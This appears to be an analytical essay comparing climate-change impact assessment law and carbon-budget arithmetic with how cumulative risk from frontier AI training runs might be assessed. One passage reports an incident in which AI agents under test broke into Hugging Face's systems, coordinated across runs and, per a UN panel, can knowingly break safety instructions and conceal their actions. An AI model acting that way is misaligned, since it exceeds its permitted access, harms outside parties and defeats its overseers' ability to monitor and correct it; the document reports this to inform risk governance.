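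### Due diligence in cyberspace

States have already argued for years over whether the *Corfu Channel* rule binds them in a digital setting. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm under which no state should knowingly let anyone on its territory use information technology to commit acts that breach international law. As UNIDIR recounts, the experts' 2021 report added that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of such an act or another party has notified it in good faith. The state should then take reasonably available and feasible steps to stop the act, but it has no duty to monitor everything on its networks.

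Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule specific to cyberspace. The United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have each said publicly that they are not convinced such a rule exists yet. On the other side, Digital Watch reports that the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others complained near the end of a five-year UN process that its draft text did not adequately reflect their discussions of due diligence. According to UNIDIR, even states that accept some duty have not settled what conduct it requires, what a state must know or how serious the harm must be.

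Scholars divide along similar lines. Those who deny that a binding rule exists say there is too little state practice and too little evidence that states act out of a sense of legal obligation. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *Cyber Due Diligence*, instead describe a patchwork of protective obligations in existing international law. In their view, a state may already have duties concerning harmful cyber operations even if no single rule was made for cyberspace.

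The dispute weakens the case that custom already covers training runs. After decades of cyberattacks, governments still disagree about whether the duty to stop a known attack is binding. That duty is also narrower than impact assessment. It covers acts that are already wrongful and known to the state, and it expressly does not require the state to look for others. Assessing a training run would require looking for dangers in a lawful project that has not yet begun.

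### What the ICJ relied on

The ICJ opinion is a weak basis for a duty to assess AI risks. Its general rule on assessment, in paragraph 297, concerns "risks to the environment". The ICJ applied the duty of prevention to a global harm but did not extend it beyond the environment.

Some AI harms might count as environmental harm. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ described the environment as including the living space and health of human beings. Under that description, an engineered pandemic could be environmental harm, and so could an attack that released a chemical plant's contents. This reading would cover only part of what people fear from advanced AI, and a state that opposed it would argue that a study of possible weapons is no longer an environmental study.

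The ICJ held in paragraph 137 that it could identify a general standard of conduct for all states because the risk to the climate was "indisputably established". Under paragraph 283, the standard becomes more demanding where generally recognised science shows that significant harm is highly probable. There is no comparable agreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Uncertainty does not fully excuse a state. The ICJ agreed with an earlier ITLOS opinion that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". A lawyer could use this precautionary approach to argue that warnings from AI researchers are enough evidence to require action, but would first have to show that the duty covers the kind of harm they warn about.

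The ICJ could also draw on climate treaties, in which states had already agreed on a temperature limit and a system of national targets, to describe what co-operation requires. The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limit on total risk against which a state could assess a training run.

The duty to co-operate may be easier to extend. The ICJ traced it to the United Nations Charter's provisions on solving international problems of an economic, social, cultural or humanitarian character. AI risk could easily be such a problem, so a state that refused even to discuss it would find its refusal hard to defend. But the ICJ relied on environmental practice when it found that the duty is customary, and a duty to discuss a problem does not include a duty to assess each project that adds to it.

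### Other routes to a binding duty

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a binding duty to regulate AI development to reduce the threat of human extinction, and that this duty does not depend on the no-harm rule. They accept that scientists have not agreed on the probability of extinction, but consider it enough that the probability is not zero and the loss would be irreversible. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them.

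This argument is not limited to environmental harm and does not require physical consequences. It also suits threats of extinction, because a state would be protecting its own population and the argument would not depend on duties to people abroad. Its weak point is precaution. The ICJ said that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in deciding what conduct the duty of prevention requires. Guidance on performing an environmental duty is much narrower than a general principle that applies to every technology. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the legal meaning of precaution. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a government could regulate AI through licences or safety standards without assessing cumulative effects.

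Other writers are more cautious. According to an article in Just Security, international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, to be developed and deployed in their territory. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks at what happens after harm occurs and finds that scholars have not adequately worked out who should be responsible for cross-border AI harms or who should pay. The claim that customary international law already requires cumulative assessment of training runs goes well beyond both positions.

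### The opinions as a pattern

Whether or not the climate opinions apply to AI, a legislature can pass a law that requires a general study of all planned frontier training runs and an individual study of the largest, as the ICJ described for emissions. Several states could also write this requirement into a treaty. The law or treaty would be binding because the legislature or the parties had adopted it, and the opinions would serve as an example of how to deal with harm that no single project causes.

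Lawmakers could also specify what the courts left vague. A statute can set the amount of computing power above which a training run needs its own impact study. It can cover election interference or cyberattacks whether or not these count as environmental harm. Lawmakers need not show that scientists agree on the probability of disaster, and they often act on much weaker evidence than a court would want before declaring a rule binding on every state.

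ICT4Peace (2026) proposes a narrow binding agreement on loss of control over frontier systems and on the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The agreement would apply only above a threshold of computing power and capability, which is close to the ICJ's idea of examining the most significant activities individually. But the proposal takes its model from banking, where governments agreed after the 2008 financial crisis on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system and left the rest to national regulators. The climate opinions are therefore one possible model among others, and the ICJ's authority does not make them the best one for AI.

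A legal model has the disadvantage of binding only the states that adopt it, whereas a customary rule would bind every state. If only one country assesses its training runs, a developer can train elsewhere, and that country cannot accuse the others of breaking a duty they never accepted.

The loss need not be permanent, because national laws can eventually produce customary international law. The United States Congress passed the first national law on environmental impact assessment in 1969, and many other countries followed, until the practice was wide enough for the ICJ to rely on it in *Pulp Mills*. A similar custom for AI would probably take many national laws, and evidence that governments believed international law required them.

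## How is one project's share of climate change assessed, and has it changed decisions?

Neither court explained how to calculate what one project contributes to climate change, but assessors already have a working method. They count the emissions the project will cause, convert them into warming, compare them with what the world can still emit, and judge whether the result is significant. For a large fossil fuel project, the arithmetic takes a few minutes. Most disputes are about which emissions to count and what makes the result significant.

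### Counting the emissions

Assessors usually sort emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 emissions come from sources that the company controls, such as the diesel its trucks burn or the methane that escapes from a coal seam. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers other emissions that result from its activities, including those from customers using its products.

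Nearly all emissions from fossil fuel projects are scope 3. Gloucester Resources' own study for its proposed Rocky Hill coal mine in New South Wales estimated about 1.6 million tonnes of scope 1 emissions over the life of the mine, 0.2 million of scope 2 and 36.3 million of scope 3. The mine's direct emissions and those from its electricity use made up less than 5 per cent of the estimated total.

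Until the UK Supreme Court decided *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), British law was unclear on whether an oil project's assessment had to include the emissions from burning the oil. Surrey County Council had allowed a developer to extract oil from six wells at Horse Hill over 20 years, based on a study that covered only the greenhouse gases from the site itself. The judges held, by three votes to two, that the permission was unlawful. Both sides agreed that the oil would inevitably be refined and burned, and that assessors could estimate the resulting emissions by an established method. The majority therefore concluded that these emissions were effects of the project, wherever in the world they occurred.

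The majority did not extend this reasoning to every raw material. Steel has many possible uses, so a council might reasonably decide that nobody can estimate the emissions from the cars or aircraft eventually made from it. Lord Sales, who dissented, thought that central government should deal with the emissions from burning fuel through national policy, and that a local council should not base decisions on its own views about those emissions.

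The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion to the *Finch* majority in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), a case about licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. It held that a study of a petroleum project must at least quantify the project's expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel at home and abroad. The judgment became final in January 2026.

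The count also needs a baseline, because a project's contribution is the difference it makes to emissions. For a new road in England, assessors model traffic on the surrounding network with and without the road, forecast the emissions in each case for each year over several decades, and subtract one total from the other. The baseline for a coal mine is more contentious, because the company may claim that other mines would have supplied the same coal anyway. If this substitution argument succeeds, it can reduce the mine's assessed contribution to zero.

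### From tonnes to degrees

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so the warming it causes depends mainly on the total that people have ever emitted, and is nearly proportional to it. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes raises the global temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The warming stays nearly proportional because two effects roughly cancel out. As emissions add up, each further tonne in the air traps slightly less heat, but the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of what people emit.

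An assessor can therefore convert a project's emissions into warming with one multiplication:

warming in °C = 0.45 × emissions in billions of tonnes ÷ 1,000

A project that causes 100 million tonnes (0.1 billion) of emissions adds 0.45 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000045°C of warming. The IPCC's likely range gives 0.000027°C to 0.000063°C.

A tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same warming whether people emit it early or late, so an assessor can state one project's contribution without knowing which others will go ahead. This avoids the problem faced by the official at the lake, where a test based on a critical level made the outcome depend on the order of the applications. However, damage need not rise in proportion to warming, so the assessor cannot say that 0.000045°C causes a fixed share of the world's floods.

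The method is also less accurate for methane, which coal mines and gas wells release. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide, but it breaks down within decades and does not accumulate in the same way. Assessors usually convert it into an equivalent quantity of carbon dioxide, which makes a project's emissions easier to add up but gives only a rough idea of the effect on temperature.

### What is left to emit

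The same relation yields a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit before it reaches a given level of warming. Scientists who update the IPCC's figures each year estimate that human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C from 2016 to 2025. They expect 0.10°C more from other gases and pollutants. This leaves 0.16°C before the world reaches 1.5°C, the Paris Agreement's more ambitious temperature goal.

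At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 0.16°C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. People emitted about 213 billion of those tonnes before the end of 2025, and the scientists subtract another 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. The published remainder is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, which differs slightly from this sum because of rounding. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, the world would emit that much in a little over three years.

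Even this budget gives only a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C. For an 83 per cent chance, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) estimates the remaining budget at 30 billion tonnes, which the world was on course to use up in 2026.

The project's share therefore depends on which total the assessor divides by:

| Total with which the assessor compares 100 million tonnes | Size of the total | Project's share |
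|---|---|---|
| Remaining budget for a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C | 130 billion tonnes | 0.077 per cent |
| Remaining budget for an 83 per cent chance | 30 billion tonnes | 0.33 per cent |
| World carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 | 42 billion tonnes | 0.24 per cent |
| The United Kingdom's legal limit for 2033 to 2037 | 965 million tonnes | 10.4 per cent |

The British comparison would be fair only if the project's emissions all occurred in the United Kingdom in those five years. A government that sells its oil abroad can avoid the comparison, because the emissions count towards the buying countries' totals.

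### When is a share significant?

The science does not determine which description of a project's emissions a permit authority should act on. The company's lawyer can truthfully say that no thermometer could detect 0.000045°C of warming, or that 0.077 per cent of the remaining carbon budget is negligible. An opponent can say, also truthfully, that the project would emit as much as the whole world does in about 21 hours, that it would do $10 billion of damage if each tonne does $100, or that 1,300 such projects would use up the entire budget.

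In February 2019 the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales had to decide whether the Rocky Hill mine should go ahead. Its chief judge, Brian Preston, put the mine's total emissions at 37.8 million tonnes or more, enough to cause about 0.000017°C of warming. He held that it did not matter that this might be a small fraction of the world's emissions, because climate change comes from a vast number of individual sources and governments can only solve it by dealing with each of them.

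But if every tonne matters, officials still need a way to decide which projects to refuse. Will Steffen, a climate scientist who gave evidence against the mine, argued that governments should approve no new mines or wells because existing and already approved ones would more than use up the carbon budget. Preston found this logical but did not adopt it, because it assumed that every existing mine would continue, favoured whoever had applied first, and amounted to a general policy against new fossil fuel projects.

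He preferred to consider each project on its merits. A very large mine might deserve refusal for its emissions alone, because stopping it would keep a meaningful amount of carbon in the ground. Among mines of similar size, it would be rational to refuse those that do the most harm to the landscape and the people nearby. This is a sensible way to rank projects, but it does not determine how many the official should refuse, and a judge who hears one application at a time cannot set that number.

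Before officials can use Preston's comparison to choose between projects, someone has to set a limit on total emissions. Suppose a government decides that new oil and gas fields in its waters may cause 500 million tonnes of emissions in total, and 12 companies apply to develop fields of 100 million tonnes each. Each field would still use 0.077 per cent of the world's remaining carbon budget, but it would also use 20 per cent of the government's limit, so only five can go ahead. Officials can then make that comparison to choose the five, and no company gains anything by pointing out how small its field is.

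The Institute of Environmental Management and Assessment, a British professional body, proposed another rule in guidance published in 2022. An assessor should ask whether a project helps to reduce emissions relative to a baseline consistent with reaching net zero by 2050. Neither the fact that a project emits nor the quantity alone determines whether its emissions are significant, so a small project can be significant if it departs from the path to net zero. This rule is better than a percentage, provided that the country has a credible path and the assessor can tell what it implies for a single project such as a road junction. A series of cases about English roads showed that officials can easily cite the rule and still rely on the percentage.

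### The roads around Norwich

National Highways, the government company that runs England's main roads, planned three improvements to the A47, all within 12 miles of Norwich. It compared each scheme's emissions with the United Kingdom's carbon budgets, the legal limits on national emissions over five-year periods. The shares were about 0.001 per cent for one scheme, 0.004 per cent for another and at most 0.0015 per cent for the third.

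Under national policy on roads, extra emissions were no reason to refuse a scheme unless they were large enough to have a material impact on the government's ability to meet its targets, which the policy described as "very unlikely" for any single road. Grant Shapps approved the first two schemes as transport secretary, and his successor, Anne-Marie Trevelyan, approved the third. Her decision cited the institute's guidance, but her reasons included the 0.0015 per cent figure and the government's plans for staying within the budgets.

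Andrew Boswell, who had argued against the approvals at the public examinations, took the government to court. He accepted the figures, but said the regulations required the secretary to judge the three schemes' combined emissions against the budgets. The government relied on the fact that the traffic model included all three schemes. But each study subtracts the network's emissions without its own scheme from the emissions with it, which cancels out the other two. If the network emits 100 units with the other two schemes and 101 with all three, the study reports 1 unit. None of the studies compares the combined emissions with a budget.

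The English Court of Appeal unanimously rejected Boswell's case in *Boswell v Sec of State & Anr* (2024). Noise and dust affect a particular place, so it makes sense to add up nearby sources. Carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted, so there is no scientific reason to group a road in Norfolk with its neighbours rather than with one in Oxford. The judges thought an arbitrary group would give a "spurious impression of precision". They regarded the national carbon budgets as the only meaningful comparison, and as already cumulative because they cap emissions from the whole economy.

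They were right that the grouping was arbitrary, and it would hardly have helped Boswell, since the secretary could also have called the combined figure of about 0.0065 per cent immaterial. But a national budget protects against cumulative harm only if someone checks that all the projects together will fit within it, and the officials deciding on each road could assume that someone else was doing so. The government had set no limit for transport. The High Court judge whose decision Boswell was appealing acknowledged that a limit for a sector or an area might have called for a different approach. About 61 per cent of the emissions forecast for the road network also fell after 2037, a period for which no budget had yet been set.

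The judges in *Boswell* asked whether the secretary's approach was reasonable, so another approach might also be lawful, and better. But the ruling has discouraged similar challenges. The UK Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in May 2024. Two days later, the parties to a dispute over three roundabouts in Derby agreed that *Boswell* had made one of the claimant's arguments untenable, according to the judgment in *Bain v Secretary of State for Transport* (2024).

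*Boswell* came more than a year before the ICJ said that states must assess possible cumulative effects. The two may be compatible, because the ICJ also allowed states to do this through general procedures. A British government could argue that setting carbon budgets is such a procedure. Its case would be stronger if it had also studied its road programme as a whole.

### The substitution argument

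The company proposing the Rocky Hill mine argued that refusing it would not reduce emissions, because steelmakers would still need coking coal and investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia to supply it. The company's expert added that Australian mines operated to some of the world's highest environmental standards, so emissions might rise if production moved abroad. An Australian legal website's page on the *Gloucester Resources case* calls the company's argument the "drug dealers defence", after the dealer who says that if he does not sell the drugs, somebody else will.

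The company's argument depends partly on how markets respond. If a government stops a mine that would have supplied 100 million tonnes of coal, the price rises slightly, so other producers sell more and customers buy less. If other producers replace 70 million tonnes, refusing the mine keeps 30 million tonnes out of use. Refusal has no effect only if other producers replace all the coal, which requires either that customers buy the same amount whatever the price or that rivals can expand without their unit costs rising. Both conditions are uncommon, though other producers could quite plausibly replace a large part of the coal.

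In 2017 a US federal appeals court rejected the claim of full replacement in a case about leasing public land for coal mining. The Bureau of Land Management had predicted that national emissions would be the same with or without the leases, because buyers would find the coal elsewhere. The judges held that the bureau had no evidence for this, since it had not looked at how much coal others could supply or at what price. They also called the assumption irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

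Preston gave similar reasons in Australia. It was not certain that India or Indonesia would open new mines, since both had committed to reducing emissions under the Paris Agreement and might follow Australia's example. The company had produced no evidence about prices or alternative supplies. He also found the argument logically flawed, because a mine's unacceptable impact does not become acceptable when a hypothetical mine elsewhere might have the same impact.

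His findings of fact support his conclusion less than they seem to. He found that production would not move abroad and that the world did not need Rocky Hill, relying on evidence that other Australian mines, already open or approved, could meet the demand for coking coal. But if they could, steelmakers might have bought from them instead and burnt much the same amount. The refusal probably prevented less than 37.8 million tonnes of emissions, and nobody estimated how much less.

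His remaining point, about logic, concerns responsibility and does not depend on the market. A permit authority is answerable for its own permits, as other governments are for theirs. The European Court of Human Rights has taken a related view of states' responsibility for climate harm. It does not require proof that the harm would not have occurred without the authorities' failure, which is the proof that governments relying on substitution say is missing.

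A responsible official may still want to know the real effect of refusing a permit, particularly if the replacement would be dirtier. She can ask for the project's full emissions and a separate estimate of the net change after substitution, with the evidence for it. Another American ruling, from 2017, on gas pipelines in the south-east, is consistent with this approach. The judges found that the possibility of gas partly replacing dirtier coal did not excuse the regulator from estimating the emissions from the gas. AI developers also use the substitution argument when they say that a rival would build the same model.

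### Assessing a whole programme

Because a strategic assessment comes before any individual permit, it is the natural place to consider the combined effect of many projects. The Protocol on Strategic Environmental Assessment, adopted in Kyiv in 2003 and in force since 2010, requires its parties, mostly European states, to assess official plans and programmes that are likely to have significant effects on the environment or health, including cumulative effects. For policies and legislation, the parties only have to "endeavour" to take such concerns into account. A national energy policy can therefore be adopted without the full procedure, even though it may influence the combined effect more than any plan does.

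The high seas biodiversity agreement (BBNJ), adopted in 2023 and in force since January 2026, is more explicit about cumulative harm. Its definition of cumulative impacts covers the combined effects of different past, present and reasonably foreseeable activities, the repetition of similar activities over time, and the consequences of climate change and ocean acidification. States must take potential cumulative impacts into account when they decide whether an activity needs a full study. Otherwise, activities that look minor on their own could all go ahead without one. For strategic assessments, however, the parties only have to consider conducting them.

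Norway's system shows what can go wrong when assessment happens in several stages. The government first opens an area of sea to exploration, after a strategic assessment and public consultation. It then grants exploration licences, for which the law does not formally require an assessment or consultation. Finally, a company that finds oil or gas submits a plan to develop the field, normally with another assessment.

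In 2016 the Norwegian government granted ten licences in the Barents Sea without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth Norway challenged the decision. Norway's Supreme Court held that the authorities could deal with those emissions later, either when a company applied to develop a field or through general climate policy. The organisations then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which agreed that the process had not been fully comprehensive. It also noted that the ministry had apparently approved several fields with no assessment of combustion emissions. The law allowed the ministry to waive the assessment at the development stage case by case, and the court warned that widespread waivers could "completely undermine" the purpose of assessment.

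The judges nonetheless unanimously found no violation, as Heri and Jamali (2025) note in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*. They were satisfied that future assessments would be complete, partly because the government had given an official assurance that it would assess combustion emissions before approving any new field. They also relied on European Union law, which applies to Norway in this area and prohibits assessing emissions project by project without regard to the projects' combined emissions. That is hard to reconcile with *Boswell*, since the English regulations derive from the same directive. However, the remark was brief, and the judges did not explain how an assessor should add up the emissions.

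The judges held that public authorities must assess whether a petroleum project is compatible with their obligations, under national and international law, to take effective measures against climate change. Authorities must also consult the public while all options are still open. Compatibility is a better test than a project's size, because a field could fail it even if its share of global emissions were tiny. However, a field could fail only if the state's obligations were specific enough for someone to find a conflict.

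Relying on a later stage also has a practical weakness, because the required study may not be done then either. Separate proceedings over Norway's approval of three North Sea fields have been under way since June 2023. According to FTB Chambers' *Environmental Impact Assessments and Procedural Human Rights*, the companies had assessed two of the fields without covering the effects of burning the oil and gas, and the third was exempt from assessment.

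The Norwegian courts referred questions about these fields to the EFTA Court, which interprets the rules that Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein share with the European Union. In its 2025 advisory opinion, that court held that an assessment must cover indirect and cumulative effects, even distant ones, and that a national court must eliminate the unlawful consequences of leaving out combustion emissions. The authorities can repair the omission with an assessment during the project or even after its completion, as long as this is not a way of evading the rules and the new study covers the damage already done. This is a reasonable way to treat an honest mistake, but an assessment made after an oil field is finished cannot inform the decision to build it.

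### Has assessment changed decisions?

Preston refused consent for the Rocky Hill mine, and climate change was among his reasons. He also said the mine's damage to the landscape and the community would have justified refusal on its own, with the emissions adding "a further reason". The case therefore shows that a judge can count a project's emissions against it, but not that the emissions changed the result.

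The Rocky Hill decision did not transform the approval of coal mines in New South Wales. Another challenge to a mine failed within weeks, as the lawyers Thomas, Smith and colleagues (2019) reported in *Does latest NSW Land and Environment Court decision dampen interest*. They concluded that the legal minimum for assessing greenhouse gases is not necessarily best practice.

*Finch* had more immediate consequences. In January 2025 a judge of Scotland's Court of Session held that the government had unlawfully approved two North Sea projects, the Rosebank oil field and the Jackdaw gas field, because nobody had assessed the emissions from burning their oil and gas. The companies could continue building, but could not extract any oil or gas until ministers had reconsidered the approvals, taking those emissions into account. So the requirement to count emissions can overturn even the approval of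 a very large project, at least temporarily. Refusal can also become more expensive while ministers reconsider, because the companies keep spending money on the projects.

Court cases are a poor sample for judging how often assessment works, because people sue when a study is missing or bad. Courts don't hear about a developer who read an early draft, chose a cleaner design and met no opposition. The cases do show some of the ways a study can fail. Each study for the A47 schemes had a chapter on cumulative effects, but its discussion of carbon contained little more than a statement that the earlier figures were already cumulative. The High Court judge criticised this "cursory reference" but still found the decisions lawful.

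In the United States, the government and the Supreme Court have moved in the opposite direction from Europe. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the 1969 statute that introduced impact assessment, requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. In 2003 an appeals court held that the Surface Transportation Board, the railway regulator, could not approve a line to carry cheap coal to power stations without examining the likely increase in coal burning. Other judges later required estimates of the emissions from leases and pipelines. In 2018 one judge rejected an agency's "facile conclusion" that a lease's emissions were too minor to matter.

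The Supreme Court reversed this trend in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The justices held, without dissent, that the same board did not have to study the effects of drilling at one end of the line or refining at the other, since these were separate projects over which it had no authority. They also told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on how much to study. A few months earlier, the White House council that oversees NEPA had withdrawn its regulations, which had guided federal agencies since the 1970s. The statute remains in force, and each agency now follows its own procedures. The change is serious for cumulative harm because officials can leave the effects of drilling and refining out of the total.

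Critics of impact assessment call it a paper exercise because the developer usually writes or pays for the study, and the authority must consider it but may approve the project regardless. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Finch*, a case about the Horse Hill oil wells, that the legislation does not prevent consent for a project likely to cause significant harm. Even Baker (2025), who welcomed the ICJ's opinion in *ICJ Advisory Opinion* as head of the International Association for Impact Assessment, predicted that some would challenge it and others would probably ignore it.

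The usual reply is that other people can use the information in a study. The majority in *Finch* said the purpose of such a study was to ensure that authorities decide with full knowledge and public awareness of the consequences. In Rocky Hill, for example, the judge used the figure of 36 million tonnes from the company's own study as a reason to refuse the mine. Boswell lost the road cases, but the inspectors acknowledged the detail of his submissions, and the later decisions addressed his argument about combined emissions at some length.

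Those two cases also suggest that a study is likely to matter when whoever decides on the project can refuse it because of its emissions. The Australian court was deciding the application itself, so Preston could refuse the mine once he had weighed the emissions. The English judges could only ask whether the secretary had acted lawfully, and the secretary was applying a policy under which extra emissions almost never justified refusal. Better studies of the A47 would have changed little unless the government had also changed that policy.

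## What total risk does a single training run add to?

Assessors can measure a coal mine's emissions against the carbon budget because a tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same warming whoever emits it. To assess a training run the same way, they would need a total for AI and a way to measure what one run adds to it. The obvious total is the aggregate risk from all frontier AI development. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so an estimate of the total has to specify the harm, such as an attack that kills a thousand people, and the period, such as a year. What one run adds depends on how AI risk accumulates, and it may not accumulate as carbon does.

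### Does AI risk pile up like carbon?

Each tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries, so the warming from new emissions adds to the warming from past ones. The model from a training run adds risk only while somebody can use or steal it, or while it operates outside its developer's control. If a developer trains a model, finds it useless and deletes every copy, the run adds nothing to next year's risk.

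Unlike tonnes of emissions, training runs also differ from one another. One run may produce a good translator, while another of the same size produces a model that finds security flaws in water companies' software. An official who only counted runs would treat the two as equal.

### Twenty chances of one disaster

The total could instead consist of many separate chances of the same disaster, like the chance that at least one of 20 old dams will burst this winter. Suppose that developers carry out 20 frontier training runs in a year, and that each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to the disaster, however the others turn out. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Each run has a 99.5 per cent chance of passing without disaster. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.995 multiplied by itself 20 times over, or about 90.5 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster is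 therefore about 9.5 per cent. For n runs that each carry a chance p, the formula is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a regulator allowed each run a risk of up to 1 per cent, all 20 would pass easily, but their combined risk would be more than nine times that limit. If developers did another 20 such runs the next year, the chance of a disaster over the two years would be about 18 per cent.

A regulator can also start with a limit on the total risk and derive a limit for each run. To keep the combined risk of the 20 runs below 1 per cent, it could allow each run only about 0.05 per cent, a tenth of the risk in the example. With 40 runs, it could allow each only about 0.025 per cent. Deriving the limit for one run therefore requires a forecast of how many runs there will be.

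When the probabilities are small, the total is close to their sum. The twentieth run raises the total from about 9.1 to 9.5 per cent, nearly the full half a percentage point of its own risk. An assessor who knew the risk of one run could therefore state its contribution without knowing much about the others, as with a project's emissions. This does not hold when the total is already high. If the other 19 runs together carried a 90 per cent chance of disaster, the twentieth would add only 0.05 percentage points. Its developer could then correctly say that its run barely changed the total risk, because the other runs were so dangerous.

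### When the runs share a flaw

The formula holds only if the runs fail independently of one another. Suppose instead that all 20 developers use the same training method, which has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw that leads to disaster. Every run fails if the flaw exists, and none fails otherwise. The total risk is then 0.5 per cent, and the twentieth run adds nothing to it.

A study of any one run would report a risk of 0.5 per cent in both cases. If about half of each run's risk came from a shared flaw and half from its developer's own mistakes, the total would be about 5.1 per cent. The study's result is therefore consistent with any total between 0.5 and 9.5 per cent. Studying that run more carefully would not narrow the range, because the total depends on how much of their risk the runs share.

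A shared flaw is less dangerous than independent risks only if a single failure would be as bad as many, and more dangerous if the world could recover from one failure but not from many at once. With independent runs, the chance of two or more failures is about 0.45 per cent, and the chance that all 20 fail is practically zero. With a shared flaw, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that all 20 fail together.

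There is reason to expect frontier runs to share some flaws. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's gravest concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, the problem could recur in other developers' models, since they may use the same methods.

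The incident also casts doubt on the assumption of independence. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated across separate runs through a software tool that nobody had designed for that purpose. These were test runs, not training runs, but multiplying the agents' separate chances of misbehaving would have given the wrong answer.

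The structure of the industry also suggests that training runs share some of their risk. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that only a handful of firms have trained frontier models, and that access to such models is increasingly important for producing the next generation. A flaw might therefore pass from one model to its successors. None of this shows how much of each run's risk is shared, though, and developers can also learn from one another's failures. If the first accident is small and they hear about it, they may fix the flaw before the next run.

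A single study of a common training method would cover a shared flaw for every run that uses the method, just as a ministry can assess 40 power stations in one general study. Only a study of an individual run could find a mistake peculiar to one developer.

### A slow build-up of smaller harms

The harm considered so far is a single event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could also cause a catastrophe by accumulation, with many smaller disruptions gradually weakening society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

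She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments have extended surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of news riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

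Kasirzadeh likens this process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor. The individual contributions are similarly small, but warming is nearly proportional to total emissions, whereas the harms in her scenario amplify one another and have critical thresholds. Suppose a wave of fraud and a long power cut would each cost a country $1 billion alone, but $3 billion together because the victims could not reach their banks. Whichever came second would appear to cost $2 billion. An assessor dividing the damage between them would face the same problem as the official at the lake, whose answer depended on who had applied first.

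A training run is also several steps removed from harms of this kind. The same model may write propaganda for one customer and help another diagnose cancer, so its contribution to these harms depends largely on who uses it and for what.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that earlier civilisations were far less connected than today's, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies around the world. The pandemic shows that shocks now spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She answers that the model is realistic because it is complex, and that researchers should build simulations and look for early warning signs. Until they do, her hypothesis cannot give a figure for any one training run, but it suggests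 that an official who counts only sudden disasters may be leaving out part of the total risk.

Her governance proposals reflect this difference. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI development and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. An assessment of training runs would fit into the central oversight, but monitoring sectors after models are in use would probably reveal more about the slower harms.

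### Computing power as the unit

Computing power might seem to be the equivalent of the tonne, because every run uses it. Developers measure it in operations, the individual calculations performed in training, and can forecast the number before a run starts, which is when an assessor needs it. In addition, much of the recent progress in AI has come from using more computing power, and researchers have found fairly regular relations between the two, known as scaling laws.

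Governments have used training compute for this reason. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" if their training used more than 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government if a model's training used more than ten times that many.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Compute is a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves a rough guide to its risk. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

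The link between computing power and ability weakens as methods improve. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year (another invented figure), a model that took 10^26 operations in the first year would take about 6 × 10^24 four years later, which is below the EU's threshold. An inventory of operations would count the later model as a sixteenth of the first, even though both have the same ability.

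Developers also improve models after the main run, and a count that stops when that run ends leaves out these improvements. Developers can train models further on particular tasks, connect them to tools such as a web browser, or let them use more computing power on each answer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes recent progress partly to new training techniques and to this extra computing power.

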